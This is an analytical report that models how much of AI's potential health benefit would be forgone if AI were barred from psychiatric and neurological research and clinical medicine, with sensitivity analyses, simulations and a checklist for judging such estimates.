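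Bostrom also made one of the best-known arguments for patience. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. That figure counts everyone who might live in the future, while his 2026 paper counts only people alive now. Olle Haggstrom replies to the 2026 paper in *full speed ahead*, writing as someone alive now. He is 58, fears that AI could kill him before he is 65, and calls the case for going faster abhorrent in present circumstances.

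Some patients would accept a delay. Transformer quotes Emma Pierson, a Berkeley professor with roughly a one-in-four inherited risk of breast cancer, who wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if it allowed a more careful approach to AI. But she was speaking for herself, and the restriction would make people with schizophrenia or dementia wait longest for everyone's safety while laboratory research on cancer went ahead. That is harder to justify than a delay shared equally by everyone.

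### Effects that make the loss larger

Keeping AI out of psychiatry would also harm patients' physical health. Analysts at Truist Securities, quoted in BioSpace's report on pemvidutide, say that about 90% of people with alcohol use disorder develop fatty liver and about half have high blood pressure. About 65% are also overweight, so drinking doesn't explain all of this, but a treatment that reduced heavy drinking should prevent some liver and heart disease.

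The earlier calculation of early deaths gives a rough estimate of the whole effect. If mental disorders cause half of the extra risk of death among people who have them, the disorders account for 7.9% of the world's deaths, or about 143 million YLLs a year. If unrestricted AI would avert a fifth of these YLLs by treating the disorders, that would be 29 million DALYs a year, about 4% of all the DALYs AI would avert under the working values for the middle list. The restriction would lose most of this benefit. The true figure may be lower, because AI would prevent some of the same deaths through better heart drugs.

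The restriction could also drive people and money out of the excluded fields. Pfizer stopped looking for new Alzheimer's and Parkinson's drugs in 2018 after years of failures. If AI made cancer researchers several times as productive and did nothing for psychiatrists, companies and ambitious students would have a similar reason to choose other fields. Discoveries made outside the excluded fields could bring some of them back, as GLP-1 drugs have done for alcohol use disorder.

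In the delay example, human researchers need 15 years to deliver a treatment that AI would deliver in five. If they put in a quarter less effort and progress slowed in proportion, they would need 20 years, and the loss by year 30 would rise from 40% to 60%. A quarter more effort would shorten the wait to 12 years and lower the loss to 28%. These figures probably overstate both changes, because many trials take a fixed time regardless of funding.

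### A working value for the excluded diseases

The loss fraction for excluded diseases can be calculated with the same weights as the estimate for other diseases. For new treatments, the calculation assumes that half of the useful discoveries would come from other fields, the generous figure from patents. If these discoveries arrive five to ten years late, patients lose between a third and two-thirds of the discoveries' value over twenty years. At the midpoint, patients keep half the value of half the discoveries, so they lose 75% of the benefit from new treatments.

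The ban on clinical work eliminates the gains in diagnosis and care, as it does for other diseases. Most prevention in these fields depends on understanding behaviour, though some, such as removing lead, does not. A loss of 80% is therefore a reasonable guess.

| Source of benefit | Share of AI's benefit in excluded diseases | Part lost | Contribution to loss fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatments | 50% | 75% | 0.38 |
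| Diagnosis and care | 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Prevention outside the clinic | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.84** |

Single-purpose tools could lower the loss fraction slightly, so 0.8 is a fair working value, with a range from 0.6 under a lenient rule to 1 if researchers and money leave the field. The exact value has little effect on the forgone share when the restriction also covers clinical medicine. With *s* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, lowering the loss fraction from 1 to 0.8 reduces the forgone share from 60% to 56%, and the harm to physical health from untreated mental illness could cancel most of that reduction.

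## The full calculation and its sensitivity

The earlier estimates combine in one short formula. Let *s* be the excluded diseases' share of the health benefit that unrestricted AI would bring, *L* the loss fraction in those diseases, and *r* the loss fraction in all other diseases. Then:

forgone share = s × L + (1 − s) × r

Suppose excluded diseases cause 20% of the burden and AI would avert the same fraction of every disease, so that s is 0.2. If L is 0.6 and r is 0.3, the forgone share is (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 + 0.24, or 36%. Two-thirds of that loss falls on patients whose diseases are not excluded.

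### The inputs

The table gives the central value, precision and source of every input for the middle list (psychiatry and neurology, without stroke) over twenty years. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, asks for these details in its manual for people who build economic models of medicine (NICE, 2022). "Inferred" means worked out from data on something closely related, and "judged" means chosen after weighing partial evidence.

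| Input | Main value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DALYs, 2023 | 2,800 million | 2,570 to 3,080 million | Measured (GBD) |
| Narrow-list DALYs | 241 million | 7% to 11% of all DALYs | Measured, except that substance use is inferred |
| Neurological DALYs | 115 million | 11% to 15% of all DALYs for the whole middle list | Inferred from the 2021 total and later growth |
| Avertable fraction, narrow list | 20% | 10% to 50% | Judged |
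| Avertable fraction, neurological disorders | 20% | 10% to 40% | Judged |
| Avertable fraction, all other diseases | 25% | Held fixed | Inferred from past trends, with a judged speed-up |
| L | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | Judged, partly from patent data |
| Care's share of AI's benefit in other diseases | 30% | 10% to 50% | Judged |
| Part of new treatments' benefit lost | 30% | 10% to 60% | Inferred from drug development times |
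| Part of care's benefit lost | 100% | 50% to 100% | Depends on the rule |
| Part of prevention's benefit lost | 20% | 11% to 42% | Judged |

The last four rows determine r, with prevention supplying a fixed 20% of the benefit and new treatments the other 80%. At their main values, r rounds to 0.49. The calculations below use the unrounded value so that each part can vary separately.

GBD's figures are only loosely "measured", since they come from statistical models with many gaps in their data. But every number about AI is weaker, because each is at best inferred.

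### The main case

The main case uses the middle list and leaves all trials and patient care to humans. The decimals are there only so readers can check the arithmetic.

| Diseases | DALYs (millions) | Avertable fraction | Averted by unrestricted AI (millions) | Loss fraction | Lost under the restriction (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders, substance use, self-harm | 241 | 20% | 48.2 | 0.8 | 38.6 |
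| Neurological disorders | 115 | 20% | 23.0 | 0.8 | 18.4 |
| All other diseases | 2,444 | 25% | 611.0 | 0.49 | 299.4 |
| **Total** | **2,800** | | **682.2** | | **356.4** |

The forgone share is 356.4 ÷ 682.2, or 52%. If the burden otherwise stayed at its 2023 level, by the end of the twenty years the world would be losing about 356 million years of healthy life annually that AI could have saved. People with heart disease, cancer, infections and other conditions outside psychiatry and neurology would bear 84% of that loss.

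### Other versions of the rule

The total benefit of unrestricted AI doesn't depend on the rule, so changing the list must keep the total at 682.2 million and only move diseases between rows. The wide list requires GBD's 2021 figures, which give a slightly different total. That total must not depend on the list either, so psychiatric and neurological conditions stay at 20%, and stroke, chronic pain and the other additions stay at 25%. The main case is still 52% with the 2021 figures, so the two rounds of calculation are comparable.

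| Case | s | L | r | Forgone share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow list, clinical medicine allowed for other diseases | 7.1% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Middle list, humans run trials, some AI allowed in care | 10.4% | 0.8 | 0.34 | 39% |
| Middle list, humans run trials and all care | 10.4% | 0.8 | 0.49 | 52% |
| Wide list, all clinical work closed, no single-purpose tools | 22.6% | 0.84 | 0.49 | 57% |

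In the first case, AI is allowed to run heart drug trials and read mammograms but not to work on depression, addiction or suicide. Out of every 100 years of healthy life that AI would have saved, people lose about nine. Nearly six of those are lost to the excluded diseases. The rest are lost because AI does less for the prevention of other diseases, such as by helping people stop smoking. The result is close to the narrow list's 8.6% share of disease burden only because the corrections happen to offset each other.

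Adding neurology to that lenient rule raises the loss from 9% to 12%. Also keeping AI out of clinical medicine raises it to 52%, so developers who want to reduce the harm should first look at what they forbid in hospitals. The second case makes an exception for software that reads scans and other images. If that software preserves half of AI's benefit in care, the loss drops to 39%.

The wide list contains nearly twice as much disease as the middle list, but the loss rises only from 52% to 57%. Patients with stroke, for example, would already lose about half of AI's benefit under the main case, because doctors would have to test and deliver new stroke treatments without it. Adding stroke to the list affects only the remaining benefit. An L of 0.84 may be too low here, since a longer list leaves fewer open fields whose discoveries could help the excluded ones, but even an L of 1 would give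 a forgone share of only about 60%.

### Which inputs move the answer most

A one-way sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time across its range and leaves the others at their main values. Varying r as a single number from 0.25 to 0.7 gives main-case results between 31% and 71%. No input about the excluded diseases changes the result by more than five percentage points. The table splits r into its parts and ranks them with the other inputs.

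| Input | Range tried | Forgone share | Movement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care's share of AI's benefit in other diseases | 10% to 50% | 40% to 65% | 25 |
| Part of new treatments' benefit lost | 10% to 60% | 43% to 66% | 22 |
| Part of care's benefit lost | 50% to 100% | 39% to 52% | 13 |
| Part of prevention's benefit lost | 11% to 42% | 51% to 56% | 6 |
| List of excluded diseases | Narrow to wide | 51% to 56% | 5 |
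| L | 0.6 to 1 | 50% to 54% | 4 |
| Avertable fraction, narrow list | 10% to 50% | 51% to 55% | 4 |
| Avertable fraction, neurological disorders | 10% to 40% | 52% to 53% | 1 |
| Middle list's burden share | 11% to 15% | 52% to 53% | 1 |

Health economists often draw such a ranking as a "tornado" chart, with the longest bar at the top. The avertable fraction for other diseases has no separate bar, because only its ratio to the other two fractions matters.

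The formula explains why the bottom of the table is so flat. It can be rearranged as:

forgone share = r + s × (L − r)

The inputs about excluded diseases affect the answer mostly through s, whose effect is proportional to the difference between L and r. In the main case the difference is 0.31, so raising s by ten percentage points adds about three percentage points to the answer. If the rule allows clinical medicine, r falls to 0.04 and the difference grows to 0.76. The choice of list then becomes the largest influence, moving the answer from 9% to 21%, and the avertable fraction for the narrow list moves it from 9% to 18%. Better evidence on disease burden and on how treatable mental illness is would therefore most improve an estimate for a lenient rule, while a strict rule calls for better evidence on hospitals and trials.

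These rankings depend on giving each input a range that reflects how uncertain it is. When researchers have no published range for an input, they sometimes vary it by a flat 25% either way, as *Association between a regional reimbursement policy and treatment escalation* did in a model of treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs. Here, varying the narrow list's avertable fraction by only 25% would move the result by one point instead of four, and the chart would show the least certain number in the calculation as one of the most reliable.

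NICE accepts the use of implausible values to settle whether an input deserves attention. If we set L to 0, which implausibly assumes that patients with excluded diseases lose nothing, the forgone share is still 44%. The loss therefore cannot be small while clinical medicine stays closed to AI, however much cancer research might help psychiatry.

The manual also recommends finding the *switching value*, the point at which an uncertain input would change a decision. A government might refuse any rule that gave up more than a quarter of AI's health benefit. In the main case, r would have to fall to 0.19 for the rule to meet this limit, which is below the whole plausible range. If the limit were half, the switching value would be 0.47, too close to the working value of 0.49 for the estimate to show whether the rule meets it.

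### Varying everything at once

Setting every input to its lowest value, with r at 0.25, gives 27%, and setting every input to its highest gives 76%. That range is too wide to be much use, because all the inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. A simulation deals with this by drawing a value for each input at random, calculating the forgone share, and repeating the process thousands of times:

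1. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution.
2. Draw one value from each distribution, keeping related inputs consistent with one another.
3. Calculate s and r from those values, then the forgone share.
4. Repeat, sort the results, and report the mean and the range that contains the middle 90%.

Triangular distributions suit most of the judged inputs here, because those inputs have a low, a likely and a high value. *Health-economic evaluation of an AI-powered decision support system for anemia management*, a study of software for kidney patients, used triangular distributions for inputs with a minimum, a maximum and a likely middle value. Where little was known about the shape, it used a uniform distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely.

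The kidney study found that 1,000 draws were enough for stable results, and *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* based its intervals on 250. With the ranges used here, 1,000 draws would leave a random error of about 0.3 percentage points in the mean, and 10,000 would leave about 0.1. Both errors are much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

*A two-stages global sensitivity analysis by using the δ sensitivity index* warns that ignoring known correlations between inputs can badly distort a simulation. The direction of the error varies. In a model of radiation doses from a cancer therapy, *Impact of correlated PBPK parameters on intra‐patient global sensitivity analysis* found that leaving out correlations generally made the results look more uncertain than they were.

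At least four groups of inputs are related here:

- The shares of benefit from new treatments, care and prevention must add up to 100%. A simulation can draw care's share, keep prevention at 20% and give new treatments what is left.
- L and r should rise together, because any benefit from using AI in trials and care would be lost in both groups of diseases.
- The burdens of psychiatric and neurological disease share some errors, since GBD takes all its disability weights from the same surveys.
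- Care's share of the benefit is related to the part of new treatments' benefit that is lost, but the sign is unclear. If AI mainly designs better drugs, new treatments supply more of the benefit and humans can test them with less loss, so both numbers fall together. If AI mainly shortens trials, new treatments again supply more of the benefit, but keeping AI out of trials loses more of it. One number then rises as the other falls.

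The formula is nearly linear over these ranges, so adding up the variances of the inputs approximates a full simulation fairly well. The table shows the results for the main case. The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.5 between L and r, and of either 0.5 or −0.5 for the fourth pair.

| How the inputs are related | Mean | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 55% | 44% to 66% |
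| Care's share and the loss in new treatments rise together | 55% | 40% to 69% |
| One rises as the other falls | 56% | 47% to 65% |

The means are slightly above the main case's 52% because several ranges extend further above their working values than below them. For example, the narrow list's avertable fraction could be 30 points higher than its working value but only 10 points lower. NICE generally prefers the mean of a simulation to the result from central values, unless the model is linear. Either is acceptable here if it is clear which one is used.

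The widest of the three ranges is the safest to report, since nobody knows the sign of the fourth correlation. If AI were barred from work on psychiatric and neurological disease, and from clinical medicine for any disease, people would lose about 55% of the health benefit it could bring within twenty years, and probably between 40% and 70%. On the same assumptions, the chance that the loss exceeds half is roughly 70%.

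The result for a lenient rule should appear beside it as a separate number. If the rule allows the middle list and clinical medicine, the same method gives a mean of about 15% and a range of roughly 10% to 20%. Averaging 15% and 55% would give 35%, which describes a rule that nobody has proposed. NICE allows modellers to assign probabilities to competing structures and average over them, which makes sense when one structure is true and nobody knows which, but people would choose how strict the restriction is.

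### Getting better judgements

The ranges for the judged inputs are guesses, and a panel of experts could improve some of them. *Structured expert elicitation* is a formal way of asking experts about an uncertain quantity and turning their answers into a probability distribution. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares five established methods. The methods differ mainly in whether the experts talk to one another and how the organisers combine their answers.

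In the Sheffield method, each expert gives a private estimate, and a facilitator then leads the group towards a shared one. The modified Delphi method uses repeated rounds instead of discussion, and experts may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. Cooke's method tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. In the IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates, discuss them, and then give a second private estimate. The UK Medical Research Council's method normally averages private estimates with equal weights.

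Soares and colleagues suggest that discussion may help most when evidence is thin, as it is here, but warn that seeking consensus can make the final range too narrow. Amodei and Teslo disagree about whether AI can shorten trials, and a panel that talked them into a compromise would hide one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation. Organisers would preserve that uncertainty by collecting private estimates and combining them afterwards. Cooke's weighting is attractive in principle, but an expert who knows how long past trials took may be no better at predicting what AI will change.

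People anchor on the first number they hear, so all five methods ask for the lowest and highest plausible values early. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject, even if they have no training in probability, and asking about things they might observe directly. A cardiologist cannot observe r, but could estimate how many months AI might save in recruiting patients for a heart drug trial. The same work found little empirical evidence for almost any choice of method, so no procedure guarantees a good answer.

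Experts may also have a stake in the result. Executives of AI companies have reasons to expect large benefits, and psychiatrists may not want to call their own field hopeless. An organiser should include people with different interests and publish each person's reasons alongside their estimates. Forsyth (2025) notes that readers often dismiss expert judgements as "best guesses" when the methods are not transparent.

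*Use and Acceptability of Structured Expert Elicitation in NICE Technology Appraisals* (2026) reports that NICE's committees accepted all or some of the inputs elicited from experts in six of eight appraisals. In one of the other two, the committee objected partly because the company had used expert judgement for only one of the treatments being compared. Asking a panel how much psychiatric illness AI could avert, while leaving every other disease at an assumed 25%, would invite the same objection.

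It may not be worth asking an expert panel to estimate the avertable fraction for mental illness under advanced AI. Soares and colleagues point out that experts sometimes know too little to narrow a range at all, and this may be such a case. The fraction also changes the main result by only four points. A panel would do more good by estimating how much of AI's benefit will come from better care and how much AI could speed up trials.

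### A checklist for someone else's estimate

Most faults in an estimate of the forgone share show up in the answers to six questions.

1. **Do all the burden figures come from one round of GBD?** Each round revises the whole series back to 1990. *Global Burden and Inequalities in Mental Disorders Across Countries and Territories*, which uses the 2021 round, gives 89.6 million DALYs from mental disorders in 1990, while the 2023 round gives 83.6 million for the same year. Their share of all DALYs was 4.9% in the 2019 round, according to *Importance of providing pharmaceutical care for patients using psychotropic medicines*, 5.4% in the 2021 round and 6.1% in the 2023 round. Anyone who reads those three numbers as a trend is mixing changes in health with changes in method.

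2. **Does it count any disease twice?** The excluded diseases and all other diseases should add up exactly to GBD's total for the year. Autism, stroke and suicide are the likeliest to appear in two places.

3. **Does it present a burden share as a loss?** The two are equal only under the three assumptions given with the original formula, so a reader should look for an avertable fraction and a loss fraction.

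4. **Does it treat clinical medicine as a group of diseases?** The usual sign is a third percentage added to those for psychiatry and neurology. For example, someone might take the 24.8% of UK research money that goes to clinical studies and add it to the middle list's 12.7% of DALYs. The sum, 37.5%, looks plausible, but it mixes money with years of health and counts psychiatric trials twice.

5. **Does it give a time horizon?** The share lost to a delay depends heavily on the period, so a percentage without one is hard to interpret.

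6. **Does it account for what humans would still do?** Their work should lower the estimated loss only if there is a reason to think they would achieve more than they would have in a world without AI.

The claim that "mental disorders are 6% of the burden, so 6% is lost" passes the first two tests but fails the third. The 6% is the right figure from GBD 2023, and using a single cluster avoids double counting. But a 6% loss does not follow from that figure, because the claim leaves out clinical medicine, gives no period, and ignores what patients would still gain from human researchers and from AI's work in other fields.

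We can correct the claim one step at a time using the working values. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Forgone share |
|---|---|
| The claim as stated | 6.1% |
| AI averts 20% of mental disorders' burden but 25% of most other diseases' | 5.0% |
| Patients with mental disorders keep a fifth of AI's benefit | 4.0% |
| Some prevention of other diseases requires knowledge of behaviour | 7.8% |
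| The restriction also covers all clinical medicine | 51% |

The 6% figure is therefore a reasonable guess for a rule that keeps AI out of psychiatry only, though the reasoning behind it is bad. The restriction is usually described as including clinical medicine, and for that version 6% is too low by a factor of about eight. The claim also omits addiction, suicide and neurology, but adding them raises the loss only from 51% to 52%.
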